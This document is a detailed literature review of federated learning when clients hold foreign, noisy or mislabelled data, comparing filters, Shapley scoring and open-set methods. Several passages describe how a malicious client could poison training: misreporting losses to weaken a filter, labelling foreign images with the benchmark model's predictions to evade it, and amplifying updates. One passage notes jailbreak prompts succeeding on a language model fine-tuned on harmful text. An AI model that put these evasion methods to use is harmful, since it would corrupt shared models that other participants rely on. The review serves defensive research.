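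The server first trains an image generator on half of Tiny-ImageNet and sends it to the clients. Each client uses it to generate artificial images, which it labels "unknown". In the main comparison, each client generates 40% to 80% as many artificial images as it has genuine ones. The server adds an eleventh output for the "unknown" label to everyone's model, so the models can still be averaged. After training, the server switches this output off.

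Mohamad and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, four of which trained in each round. A parameter α controls how evenly the classes are spread across the clients. At α = 1 the clients hold uneven mixtures, and at α = 0.01 a client typically holds a single class. They compared methods including FedIR, which reweights each client's samples to match the overall mix of classes, and FedProx, which penalises client models for moving far from the global one. The scores are relative accuracies, apparently percentages of the accuracy the same small network reached when trained centrally, which was only about 54%.

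| Method | α = 1, 125 rounds | α = 1, 500 rounds | α = 0.01, 125 rounds | α = 0.01, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.9 | 88.3 | 40.4 | 60.8 |
| FedIR | 77.7 | 89.4 | 51.8 | 69.0 |
| FedProx | 63.9 | 91.4 | 28.8 | 48.6 |
| FedOS | 77.9 | 95.9 | 46.6 | 69.1 |

FedOS clearly beats plain averaging in every column. Its lead over FedIR at α = 0.01 is too small to show that it is better, particularly since the table has no error bars and training was unstable at that α. Mohamad and colleagues also chose different settings for FedOS at the two values of α. They say limited computing power restricted the number and quality of their experiments.

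*Virtual Homogeneity Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, supports the general idea. Every client received the same set of noise images, produced by an untrained image generator. The images formed separate classes, with labels that agreed across clients. Adding these images to the training data raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.0% to 86.5% with ten clients. An extra term that pulls the network's internal features for genuine images towards those for the noise images raised it to 87.8%.

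Part of the benefit seems to come from giving all clients something in common, which keeps their models from drifting apart. When Tang and colleagues trained the global model on the noise images first and then ran ordinary FedAvg, accuracy hardly changed, at 80.4%. The full method helped most where the clients' data differed most, raising FedAvg's accuracy from 41.7% to 71.9% when each client held two classes. It did not help on CIFAR-100 with five local passes per round, where FedAvg's accuracy stayed at 69.8% and two other training algorithms each lost more than a percentage point.

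An "unknown" class has also helped in one-shot federated learning, where clients train once and the server combines their models' predictions by voting. Without this class, models that have seen only some of the classes make confident predictions on images of the others. *Towards Addressing Label Skews in One-Shot Federated Learning*, by Diao, Li and He, describes FedOV, in which clients corrupt their own images to make outliers and label them "unknown". This improved accuracy when clients lacked some classes. But in a later comparison in *FedLPA* (2023), with two MNIST digits per client, FedOV's accuracy fell from 71.0% after 10 local epochs to 64.5% after 200, while the rival method's rose from 47.9% to 69.6%.

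### One client with foreign images of its own

In FedOS and the noise-image study, every client receives the same kind of auxiliary data, trains on it alongside genuine data, and uses labels that do not conflict with the task's. An attacker's foreign images meet none of these conditions. The success of the two methods is therefore little evidence about whether a single client with shoes labelled as digits would be harmless. The central experiments by Wei and colleagues are closer to this case but differ from it in several ways.

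An attacker has no reason to label foreign images at random, since giving them all the same label is just as easy and lowered accuracy in centralized training. When honest clients collect data badly, their labels fall somewhere between random and all the same, depending on whether they come from a keyword search, a careless annotator or the model itself.

The attacker can also use very few images. A client that makes five passes through 600 foreign images in each of 100 rounds trains on every image 500 times, compared with about 33 times for the full 300K collection. This gives the client ample opportunity to memorise the images, although averaging between rounds undoes part of what it learns.

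The larger difference may be that a client with only foreign images has no genuine data to correct its training during a round. In the central experiments, half of every batch was genuine, so the network could immediately correct any step that made it worse at the task. If the client's labels are random, its model drifts towards equal probabilities for all classes, and nothing in its data indicates that genuine digits should be an exception. If all its images are labelled 7, its model can reduce the error by raising the output for 7 on every input, including genuine digits.

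Averaging dilutes the effect of one client's foreign images, and honest clients' updates move the global model back towards the task in later rounds. If each of ten equal clients took one small step per round, one client's foreign images would count as a tenth of a mixed batch, well below the half that did no harm in the central experiment. But FedAvg clients usually take many steps before the server averages their models, and the comparison becomes less accurate as those models diverge.

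## Other datasets mixed into clients' data: handwritten characters, street numbers and objects

A phone that helps train a character classifier may also hold thousands of unrelated pictures, some with tags that happen to match the classifier's labels. Tuor, Wang and colleagues studied this case in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (2020). Their clients are honest and cooperative but hold a mix of relevant and irrelevant images that they cannot tell apart. Unlike the unrelated photographs in the central experiments by Wei and colleagues, these foreign images have fixed labels and are spread across many clients.

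### Foreign images that keep their class numbers

Tuor and colleagues used seven image collections: MNIST, SVHN, FEMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Chars74K. Chars74K contains the same 62 letters and digits as FEMNIST, taken from photographs, handwriting and computer fonts. In each experiment, one collection was the target, which defined the task. The researchers converted images from one or more of the other collections to the target's size and colour format and added them as foreign samples.

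The foreign images keep their class numbers. Images from the first 62 classes of CIFAR-100 take the labels of FEMNIST's 62 classes in order, so every apple (CIFAR-100's first class) becomes an example of FEMNIST's first character. But when both datasets contain digits, the label is also correct. An SVHN 7 added to MNIST is labeled 7 and counts as noise only because the task is to recognize handwriting.

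Experiments with FEMNIST have 370 clients, each holding one writer's characters, and the other experiments have 100. A client receives only one class from any collection except FEMNIST. For example, a client might hold street-number 3s and CIFAR-10 dogs, all labelled 5. A client's foreign images from one collection thus share one label, the arrangement that lowered accuracy in *Open-Sampling*.

Every client takes ten small training steps per round. Tuor and colleagues compare a model trained on filtered data with three others: one trained on all the data, one trained on the target images alone (the ideal case), and one trained only on the benchmark data, a small trusted sample of the target.

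### Three corruptions of FEMNIST

| Corruption | Corrupted share of the data | Label of a corrupted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chars74K added 1:1 | 50% | Same class number, so normally the same character |
| CIFAR-100 added 1:1 | 50% | One fixed character for each kind of object |
| Labels 0 to 31 raised by 2 at 75% of clients | About 37.5% | Wrong, though a right one exists |

In all three cases, training on all the data gave clearly lower accuracy than training on filtered data, and the filtered model came very close to the ideal one. Tuor and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves and give only one figure in the text, a gain of up to 25% from filtering. This is the best case across their experiments, and they don't link it to a particular dataset.

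The comparison does not show whether foreign images are more harmful than wrong labels, because the corrupted shares differ and the foreign images are added to the genuine ones, while the shifted labels replace correct ones. The 62 CIFAR-100 classes hold 31,000 training images, less than half of FEMNIST's 71,090, so a 1:1 mixture requires either repeating photographs or using fewer characters. Tuor and colleagues do not say which they chose, and repetition made foreign images more harmful in the central experiments.

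Still, the photographs did harm here at a 50% share, while randomly labelled ones had done none at the same share. Fixed labels are a likely reason, but the division among clients also changed, and the paper doesn't test the two changes separately. It also doesn't cover irrelevant images from the task's own dataset, such as odd digits in an even-digit task. *Game of Gradients* (2021) examines those.

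Tuor and colleagues then raised the foreign share to 75% of all training data. One test mixed CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into the target dataset, SVHN. The other mixed CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST into Fashion-MNIST as the target. Filtering again brought accuracy close to the ideal case and far above what training on all the data achieved.

The model trained only on benchmark data also did reasonably well in these two tests, because both tasks are easy enough to learn from a small sample. For SVHN, the usual 3% sample is about 2,200 images, and someone who already has that many trusted images may gain little from the clients' data. The clients' data helped more when the sample was smaller, because the benchmark model got worse while the filtered model stayed good. On FEMNIST, the filtered model's accuracy hardly changed as the sample grew from 1% to 5%.

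### How the filter chooses a cut-off

The filter runs once, before federated training starts. It scores each sample by its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the sample's label.

1. The party that wants the model splits its benchmark data in two, trains a benchmark model on one part and computes the losses on the other.
2. Each client receives the benchmark model, computes the loss of every sample it holds and sends the list of losses to the server.
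3. The server merges the clients' lists and looks for a cut-off λ. For each candidate, it ignores the client losses above λ and compares the rest with the held-out benchmark losses. It chooses the λ that makes the two distributions most alike.
4. Each client deletes its samples with losses above λ and trains on the others.

Using held-out losses in the first step matters, because a model's losses on its own training data are misleadingly low. The measure of likeness in the third step is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For any loss x, let F_V(x) be the share of held-out losses up to x, and F_P,λ(x) the same share among the client losses that survive the cut-off. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

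G(λ) = max over x of |F_V(x) − F_P,λ(x)|

Suppose there are 100 held-out samples and 200 client samples, 100 of which are foreign. These numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, the gap is computed only at the listed losses.

| Loss up to | Held-out samples | Genuine client samples | Foreign client samples | Distance with the cut-off here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0.40 |
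| 1 | 90 | 88 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.44 |

A cut-off of 2 leaves 113 client samples. Of these, 54% have a loss of at most 0.5 and 82% a loss of at most 1, compared with 60% and 90% of the held-out samples. The largest gap is 8 percentage points, which is smaller than the largest gap for any other cut-off in the table, so the server chooses 2. The clients then delete 85 of the 100 foreign samples and 2 genuine ones. The server needs only the total number of client samples at each loss, and these totals don't show which samples are foreign.

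The two lost samples might be characters in unusual handwriting. This is a real risk on FEMNIST, where the benchmark data come from only a few writers. The 15 foreign samples that remain are images whose labels are plausible under the benchmark model. In the Chars74K test, many of these may be printed letters that the model classifies correctly, which probably do little harm.

Uncertainty alone may not be enough for the filter to remove irrelevant images, although Tuor and colleagues expect the benchmark model's uncertainty about them to produce high losses. In the example they plot, the cut-off is a loss of about 4.8, which removes only samples whose label has a probability below 1%. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 62 characters would give every label 1.6%, so the filter would keep an image that merely confused it. The filter therefore removes foreign images only if the model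 is confidently wrong about them. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary networks are often overconfident on such images.

Filtering also removes the extra weight that irrelevant images would give a client in the average. A client with no samples left drops out. Rounds also become faster because each client's batch size is a fixed percentage of its remaining data.

### Clients that ignore the filter or lie to it

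Tuor and colleagues assume trusted clients. Their method depends on this assumption because the client does the deleting, and a malicious client can skip that last step and train on any data.

A malicious client can also misreport its losses, which weakens the filter for the other clients. Suppose the attacker in the example sends 150 invented losses below 0.5. The merged list then contains too many small losses, and the server can offset them only by admitting more large ones. The distance at a cut-off of 2 rises to 0.20, while a cut-off of 4 now gives 0.12, so the server chooses 4. The honest clients then keep 50 foreign samples instead of 15.

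An attacker might pass the filter even while following every step. Each client receives the benchmark model, so an attacker can label each picture of a shoe with the digit the model predicts for it. The losses are then low, and the filter keeps the pictures. The attacker has less choice of labels this way, but if the model classifies most shoes as 7s, the attacker still ends up with a large set of shoes labelled 7.

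### Damaged images, and clients with nothing clean

Li, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, damaged the images, as a dirty lens might, but left the labels unchanged. In their main tests, 15 of 20 clients held only images with heavy blur or altered contrast. With the data divided at random, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.7% to 67.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. It fell less on Fashion-MNIST, from 92.3% to 88.1%.

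Most of these images are not OOD samples in the strict sense, because a blurred picture of a cat still shows a cat. Other tests come closer by replacing whole images with black squares, Gaussian noise or artificial patterns while keeping the old labels. When the damaged data combined all of these types, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.1% under FedNova, a form of averaging that corrects for clients taking different numbers of local steps. That figure does not isolate the effect of the replaced images from that of the blurred ones.

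The most useful result for foreign samples comes from varying how much clean data a client keeps. Li and colleagues did this, again with FedNova, by changing the share of severely distorted images at the affected clients.

| Distorted share at affected clients | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 62.7% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 61.0% |
| 100% | 81.5% | 49.5% |

Raising the share of foreign images from half to four-fifths hardly affected accuracy, but removing the last fifth of clean images lowered it by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that a client's genuine data correct its model during local training. The result suggests that a client with only irrelevant data is much worse than one with mostly irrelevant data, though foreign images with misleading labels could behave differently.

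Li and colleagues' defence, FedNS, also scores the data on the client. In the first round, each client measures the size of its gradients on each batch and sends the results to the server. The server sorts the clients into two clusters and gives less weight to the cluster it judges noisy. On CIFAR-10 this raised FedNova's accuracy from 81.5% to 88.7%. Giving the noisy clients no weight produced only 82.8%, presumably because they held three-quarters of the data and the model can still learn something from blurred images. There is less reason to keep a client that holds only images of shoes. Since the clients compute the gradient sizes themselves, a malicious client can misreport them, just as it can misreport losses.

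### When cleaning makes the model worse

Both filters gave good results, but cleaning data can also lower accuracy. In *Automated Data Error Cleaning Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness* (2026), Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak used a test framework called TITANIA to compare 21 cleaning methods over 2,365 federated training set-ups. The methods filled in missing values, treated outliers or repaired labels in tables of census, medical and sensor records. Cleaning lowered accuracy in 49% of cases and raised it in 40%.

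Deleting records with outlying values is the closest of these methods to removing OOD samples. It worsened the models' predictive performance in 65–76% of cases, depending on the definition of an outlier. An extreme value in a census record may well be correct, so deleting the record can remove useful information. Methods built for federated data often did badly too. FedCorr, which repairs labels on the assumption that some clients have clean data and others do not, worsened performance in 72% of cases. A simpler label cleaner that each client ran alone improved it in 97%.

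These percentages probably overstate how many of the differences are real. Each comparison uses 100 measurements, but they come from the last 20 rounds of only five runs, and neighbouring rounds of one run are not independent. The study also contains no foreign samples, so it is only indirect evidence about the filters.

One of its findings helps explain why a trusted benchmark is valuable. When Sudlow and colleagues injected label errors into a census dataset, a combination of cleaning methods kept the model stable only up to an error rate of 20%. They attribute this limit to the label cleaner, which has to learn to recognize correct labels from the same dirty data. Tuor and colleagues train their benchmark model only on clean data, and their filter still worked when 75% of the clients' samples were foreign.

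*A Second Opinion for Every Label* offers a way around the problem for parties without trusted data. Its method, FedSO, checks each label using models that were not trained on it, so they cannot have memorised it. It then gives doubtful samples less weight instead of deleting them. FedSO beat the strongest of fifteen other methods by 2.8 to 6.2 points on photographs and brain scans. Those tests used wrong labels on genuine images, and FedSO estimates whether a label is correct partly from the mistakes a client tends to make. It is unclear how well this would work for an image of a shoe that has no correct label.

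### Text from the wrong task

No published test appears to have mixed off-task text into the federated fine-tuning of a full-size language model. The closest is *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026), which used a very small model of the same general design. The model's task is to continue the second copy of a passage that occurs twice in a 64-character string. Ten clients fine-tuned it separately with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. One client trained on a mismatched copying task.

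When the nine other clients had identical tasks, averaging all ten models gave 62.9% accuracy, compared with 79.2% when the tenth was left out. A client that used only its own model reached 78.3%. When the nine had somewhat different tasks, including the tenth lowered accuracy by only one point, from 77.0% to 76.0%. The models were averaged only once, after local training, so the honest clients had no later rounds in which to recover the lost accuracy. The 16.3-point drop in the first case is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy ordinary FedAvg would lose.

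He and colleagues' method compares the clients' weights in pairs to find a client whose differences from the others do not fit their shared pattern. It found the mismatched client in both settings, but with a detection threshold of 0.5 in one and 0.01 in the other. Choosing between these thresholds would be hard without knowing how much the honest clients differ.

Work on larger models deals with harmful or faulty text instead. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider honest clients whose private text includes harmful requests and answers. After they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data that were 40% harmful, an automated search for prompts that evade its safeguards succeeded in 77% of cases. Their remedy is a small classifier that runs on the client and replaces answers to harmful requests with refusals. The classifier uses a definition of harmful text set in advance,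 whereas a definition of irrelevant data would have to change with each task.

In *FedDQC*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions after swapping the answers in half of the samples. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.1%. Swapped answers resemble flipped labels more than foreign samples, because each question still has a right answer. The corruption may also be milder than it sounds, since both answers in the paper's example pair end in "yes" and swapping them leaves the final verdict unchanged.

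Their filter scores a sample by how much the question lowers the model's loss on the answer. If the question makes no difference, it and the answer probably do not belong together. Filtering this way, and training on the best-matched samples first, restored accuracy to 75.1%. *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar score in a procedure much like that of Tuor and colleagues. The server sets the cut-off at the average score of ten trusted samples, and the clients delete samples that score below it. With 20 clients and randomly divided data, average accuracy on medical knowledge tests rose from 34.8% to 44.3%. With a filter based only on the text's predictability, it was 36.2%.

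Neither score measures relevance to the task. If the clients are training a medical model, a correct answer to a cooking question would probably still pass both filters, because the question makes the answer easier to predict.

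## Clients whose images belong to classes the task does not have

Foreign images can resemble the task's own data much more than shoes resemble digits. For example, a classifier may need to recognize only some of the ten digits, while some clients hold images of the others. In *Game of Gradients*, Nagalapatti and Narayanam gave such images wrong labels before training began. In *FedBARE*, by Choi and colleagues, the clients' images have no labels, and the model labels them during training.

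### Odd digits in an even-digit task

Nagalapatti and Narayanam trained a three-layer network to classify the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their server picked five of ten clients in each of 100 rounds. In one setting, all ten clients held even digits. In the other, six clients held even digits and four held odd digits relabelled as even ones by a one-to-one map such as 1→0, 3→4, 5→2, 7→8 and 9→6. Each client had images of only one or two digits.

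The experiment ran plain FedAvg five times in each setting. Accuracy rose smoothly when every client had even digits, but training was unstable when four clients had odd ones. The paper shows accuracy only as curves, without numerical values.

The four clients with odd digits were only 40% of the clients but held about half of all the images, because MNIST has about as many odd digits as even ones. Each had roughly 7,600 images, against 4,900 for each of the others. The mixture also changed from round to round because clients were chosen at random. By a hand calculation, clients with odd digits outnumber the others in 26% of rounds and are absent in only 2%. This probably explains much of the instability, since a single bad round can undo the progress of several good ones.

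Both settings contained the same even digits, so the harm did not come from having fewer genuine images. But an average round included three clients with even digits in the second setting and five in the first. Some digits were therefore more likely to be missing from a round in the second setting, which may explain part of the difference.

### Scoring clients by what they add

The defence, S-FedAvg, gives each client a score based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint payoff among its members. If clients join the group one at a time, a client's Shapley value is the change in the payoff when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

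In S-FedAvg, the payoff v(X) of a group X is an accuracy. The server averages the updates from X, adds the result to the current global model and tests the model on 1,000 correctly labelled even digits. With m clients in the round, client i's Shapley value is

SV_i = (1 / m!) Σ over all orders [v(clients before i, plus i) − v(clients before i)]

In an invented example, clients A and B hold even digits and C holds odd ones. The current model has 80% accuracy. This becomes 84% with A's update alone, 82% with B's and 60% with C's. It is 90% with A and B, 78% with A and C, 74% with B and C, and 86% with all three. The table gives each client's contribution in percentage points.

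| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +4 | +6 | −4 |
| A, C, B | +4 | +8 | −6 |
| B, A, C | +8 | +2 | −4 |
| B, C, A | +12 | +2 | −8 |
| C, A, B | +18 | +8 | −20 |
| C, B, A | +12 | +14 | −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +9.7 | +6.7 | −10.3 |

The three values add up to 6 points, the total gain from 80% to 86%. A simpler score, the accuracy of the full group minus that of the group without C, gives −4. C's Shapley value is lower because it also counts the damage C does in smaller groups, where fewer good updates dilute C's update.

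The example uses the current model's 80% as the payoff of an empty group. *Game of Gradients* formally defines that payoff as zero. Using zero here would add 26.7 points to every client's value and make even C's positive, but the ranking within the round would stay the same.

After each round, the server updates the scores of the clients that took part:

new score = 0.75 × old score + 0.25 × Shapley value

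The server then picks the next five clients at random, with chances proportional to e^score. Every client starts with a score of 0.1. After one round, A is about 148 times as likely as C to be the next client drawn if the server measures accuracy in percentage points, but only 1.05 times as likely if it measures accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1. With fractions, the ratio would never exceed 1.22, even if the same values recurred in every round. Anyone who reuses the method with these settings should therefore check which scale the accuracy is on.

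### Results with the defence

With S-FedAvg, the model converged smoothly despite the four clients with odd digits. The scores of the six relevant clients fluctuated but stayed above those of the other four. The abstract of *Game of Gradients* also reports better results than the baselines in speech recognition, but the paper gives no speech figures and puts the results for datasets other than MNIST in a supplement.

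The MNIST result is encouraging because the honest clients held such different digits that a distance-based rule might have discarded some of them. S-FedAvg instead tests whether a client's update helps when combined with others. The server can also score clients on a single digit, using only validation images of that digit. Clients that held 2s scored higher on 2s than the rest, though the gap was smaller when some clients had odd digits.

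Nagalapatti and Narayanam also tested a repair for mislabelled data. They swapped the labels 2 and 4 at one client that held even digits. Once the global model was stable, the server sent the suspected clients the model's accuracy on each digit. Each of these clients then ran the model on its images, one label at a time. If the model gave a different label to some share of those images, and that share was larger than the model's accuracy on the different label, the client adopted the model's label. The client with swapped labels corrected them at round 17, and the final model was more accurate than with S-FedAvg alone.

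This repair suits only closed-set noise, since no even label is correct for a 7. It would probably leave a group of 7s labelled 8 unchanged, because the model is unlikely to give the whole group one even label as consistently as it classifies real even digits.

### Cost and trusted data

S-FedAvg samples ten of the 5! = 120 orders in which five clients can join. But five clients form only 31 non-empty groups, so the server can compute the Shapley values exactly by testing each group once. Ten sampled orders require up to 50 tests unless the server reuses results, so sampling saves nothing here. It becomes useful with more clients, since ten clients form 1,023 groups and twenty form more than a million. However, sampled values can be unreliable, and *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) notes their high variance. Nagalapatti and Narayanam recommend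 their method for federations of tens or hundreds of organisations and leave thousands of clients to future work.

All these tests use updates the clients have already sent, so nobody has to retrain a model for each group. But the server must see each update separately, and many systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the server then knows only the models before and after the round. A client can still test the new model with and without its own update, but it needs a copy of the test data.

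The validation images also define what counts as relevant. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the need to agree on a test set as one of the two main limits of Shapley scoring, alongside the computation it requires. Agreeing on one was easy in the digit experiment because the server had about 5,000 even digits of its own. But those images measure performance only on even digits, so a client whose update changed how the model labels odd digits, without lowering its accuracy on even ones, would keep a good score.

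Scoring whole clients is also crude when a client holds both relevant and irrelevant images. A follow-up paper, *Is Your Data Relevant?* (Nagalapatti, Mittal and Narayanam, 2022), gives every client a private second network that scores its samples. In each round the client sends two updates, one trained on samples chosen with these scores and one on a random selection. The server returns the difference in validation accuracy, and the client uses it to improve the scoring network. On a table of mushroom records with 20% of labels flipped, the method beat plain FedAvg even when the server had few validation samples, in a test that varied their number from 20 to 600. The method assumes honest clients. The main experiments use flipped labels or corrupted measurements, and the tests with foreign samples, which carry random labels, are again in a supplement.

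### Vehicles that the model labels as animals

The CIFAR-10 experiments in *FedBARE* use six animal classes as known classes and four vehicle classes as unknown ones. In the main setting, the server has 40 labelled images of each animal. Each round, it sends the model to 10 of 100 clients. A client accepts the model's label for an image if the model gives that label a probability of at least 95%. The client then trains on distorted versions of these images for five passes, keeping the labels fixed for the whole round. The server averages the client models and trains the result on its own labelled images for three passes.

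A vehicle enters training only if the model confidently mistakes it for an animal. These mistakes can concentrate on one class, as they did on "cat" in the run described earlier. One cause may be a general bias toward that class. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the bias adds δ to the "cat" score on every image, it multiplies the odds of "cat" against any other class by e^δ. This hardly matters for a clear picture of a frog, because the frog score leads by a wide margin. For a truck that otherwise scores equally on all six animals, a δ of about 4.6 gives "cat" a 95% probability.

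Training then reinforces the preference. The client's images have no verified labels to correct it, so each truck accepted as a cat raises the cat score on similar images. The server's labelled animal images correct some mistakes, but they include no examples of how to handle a truck.

Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, had already observed this in centralised training with the same animals and vehicles. The model spread its labels evenly across the classes for animal images but skewed them heavily for vehicle images. When all the unlabelled images were vehicles, the final model put almost all of them in one animal class, along with many genuine images of the other five animals.

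Choi and colleagues measured the damage in federated training by running an earlier method, SemiFL, with and without vehicles among the clients' images. Accuracy on animals peaked at about 73% in both runs, then fell to 64.4% without vehicles and to 16.7% with them, which is the accuracy of random guessing among six classes. By then, the model's predictions were confident enough for SemiFL to select every client image for training, compared with 7% in the run without vehicles.

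That comparison is a single pair of runs, but SemiFL also collapsed in other tests. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, which all included vehicles, its accuracy ended near 16.7% in all six runs where classes were divided most unevenly among clients, in three of the six with a milder imbalance, and in none of the six with an even division. The evenly divided runs still lost much of their peak accuracy. SemiFL did not collapse on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN, where the digits 0 to 5 were known and 6 to 9 unknown, it kept 84.8% accuracy even with the most uneven division. Foreign images that resemble the task's data therefore do not always ruin automatic labelling.

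Images from unknown classes can also harm a model in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. Choi and colleagues made the same comparison with another method on CIFAR-100, with 80 known classes and 20 unknown ones. Accuracy on the known classes followed a similar curve whether or not the clients had unknown images. But when they did, the model's confidence was a worse guide to whether a test image belonged to a known class.

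### Correcting the preference at the server

*FedBARE* adds two corrections to the server's training and leaves the clients' work unchanged. For each class k, the first correction computes b_k, the average raw score for k on labelled images of the other classes. A high b_k for "cat" means that the model gives high cat scores to dogs, frogs and birds. The server adds a penalty to the training error:

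penalty = variance of b_k across classes / variance of all raw scores

The second correction trains a separate detector for each class to decide whether an image belongs to it. The cat detector would normally learn from cats and the five other animals, but a truck's features (the numbers the network computes from an image) may lie in a direction where none of those animals lie. The server therefore creates artificial "not a cat" points in all directions around the cats, reaching just past the nearest other animal. It also creates some extra "cat" points closer in, so that the detector isn't too strict.

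The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels per class and the most uneven division of classes. Each figure is an average over three runs. The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would give 50%. The unknown images in this test include vehicles and images from other datasets.

| Server training | Vehicles accepted for training | Animals accepted with the correct label | Accuracy on animals | AUROC |
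|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the corrections | 70.7% | 57.0% | 66.6% | 75.8% |
| Preference subtracted after training | 56.1% | 52.4% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| First correction only | 27.2% | 45.4% | 68.8% | 81.9% |
| Both corrections | 21.9% | 55.6% | 69.5% | 84.0% |

In the second row, the server uses its labelled images to measure each class's excess score, and the clients subtract that excess before choosing labels. This removed only a few of the vehicles, and the results varied widely between runs. If the only problem were a fixed preference for some classes, the subtraction should have removed most of the vehicles, so the preference on vehicles must be partly different from the preference on animals.

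Accuracy rose by only about three points, not much more than the variation between runs, even though the share of vehicle images accepted fell by more than two-thirds. Either the vehicle images were doing limited harm to the animal classes in this set-up, or the server's labelled images were undoing most of that harm each round. AUROC rose by eight points, so the corrections helped more with recognising unknown images than with classifying known ones.

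Across 12 settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *FedBARE* beat FedOpenMatch by an average of 6.1 points in accuracy and 22.0 points in AUROC. FedSSB, which Choi and colleagues adapted from a method for centralised training, came closer. *FedBARE* was 0.5 to 8.6 points more accurate than FedSSB in these settings, but FedSSB had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels per class and evenly divided data (91.7% against 90.0%).

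### Consistent labels and random ones

Consistent wrong labels should affect a model differently from random ones because they give it a rule to learn. If every 7 is labeled 8, the features the model learns for 7s can also raise the score for 8 on genuine images with similar strokes. The effects of consistent labels also add up across clients, whereas those of random labels partly cancel when the server averages the updates.

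Han and colleagues ran the closest test of a consistent map, again in centralised training. They assigned each unknown class to its own known class, much as *Game of Gradients* assigns odd digits to even ones, and compared training on these images with leaving them out.

| Dataset (known/unknown classes) | Unknown images left out | Each unknown class given one known label | Each unknown class given its own extra label |
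|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6/4) | 76.2% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| SVHN (6/4) | 88.3% | 84.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (50/50) | 58.7% | 50.5% | 63.9% |

The consistent wrong labels made almost no difference when vehicles were labeled as animals, but they lowered accuracy by about four points when digits had the labels of other digits. This fits the idea that foreign images do more harm when they resemble the task's own. The true harm is probably larger, because Han and colleagues tried ten random assignments and reported the best. The same images improved accuracy when they had correct labels of their own, so the harm came from the labels.

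Han and colleagues did not test random labels on these images. Wei and colleagues found that random labels could be harmless on unrelated photographs but lowered accuracy on images of the task's own classes. Odd digits fall between these two cases because they belong to other classes but share many strokes with even digits.

*Game of Gradients* does not settle the question either, partly because it describes the labels in two ways. The introduction, which presents the five unstable runs, describes randomly flipping each odd label to an even one, while the experiments section describes the one-to-one map. If the unstable runs used the map, they show that consistent labels can do harm when some clients hold nothing else. If they used a fresh random label for each image, they show that random labels can also do harm in federated training.

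In *FedBARE*, the labels happened to concentrate on one class. The corrections reduced both this concentration and the number of vehicle images in training, so the experiments don't show how much each reduction contributed to the improvement. A direct test would keep the same vehicle images at the same clients and shuffle their labels.

*Open-Set Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) comes close to such a test, though it measures detection instead of accuracy. Its method is meant to detect faces with an unknown expression, here surprise, after a model has labeled them as known expressions. The detection score was 0.918 when the labels were spread over all the known expressions, but 0.803 when every surprised face was labeled "happiness". Part of the drop may be because surprise and happiness look somewhat alike.

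## Random images compared with flipped labels when attackers amplify their updates

The experiments described so far used different datasets, labels and shares of bad data, so they cannot show whether OOD samples do more harm than flipped labels. One research group has tried both in the same set-up. The first version of their paper, *Dynamic Federated Learning Model for Identifying Adversarial Clients* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues, 2020), covered only clients with shuffled labels. The revised version, retitled *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, added attackers with OOD samples, and Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues repeated the results in their 2022 survey. Independent results are hard to find. The benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes flipped labels but no random images.

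### Nine comparisons under plain averaging

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues name foreign and random samples as the two options but tested only random ones, so their results do not cover foreign samples such as shoes labelled as digits. They also don't state how they generated the noise, which labels the noise images carried, or what share of an attacker's data these images made up.

The tests used Fed-EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fed-EMNIST here means the digits of EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, with one client per writer. The researchers divided Fashion-MNIST among 500 clients and CIFAR-10 among 100, and gave each client only some of the classes. They trained a small convolutional network for Fed-EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they started from EfficientNet, a network already trained on a large photograph collection. Either 30 or 50 clients took part in each round.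 Attacks occurred in every round, and all attackers amplified their updates. The table gives the accuracy on genuine test images under plain averaging.

| Dataset | Attackers | No attack | Flipped labels | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-EMNIST | 1 of 30 | 96.6% | 15.9% | 40.9% |
| Fed-EMNIST | 5 of 30 | 96.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
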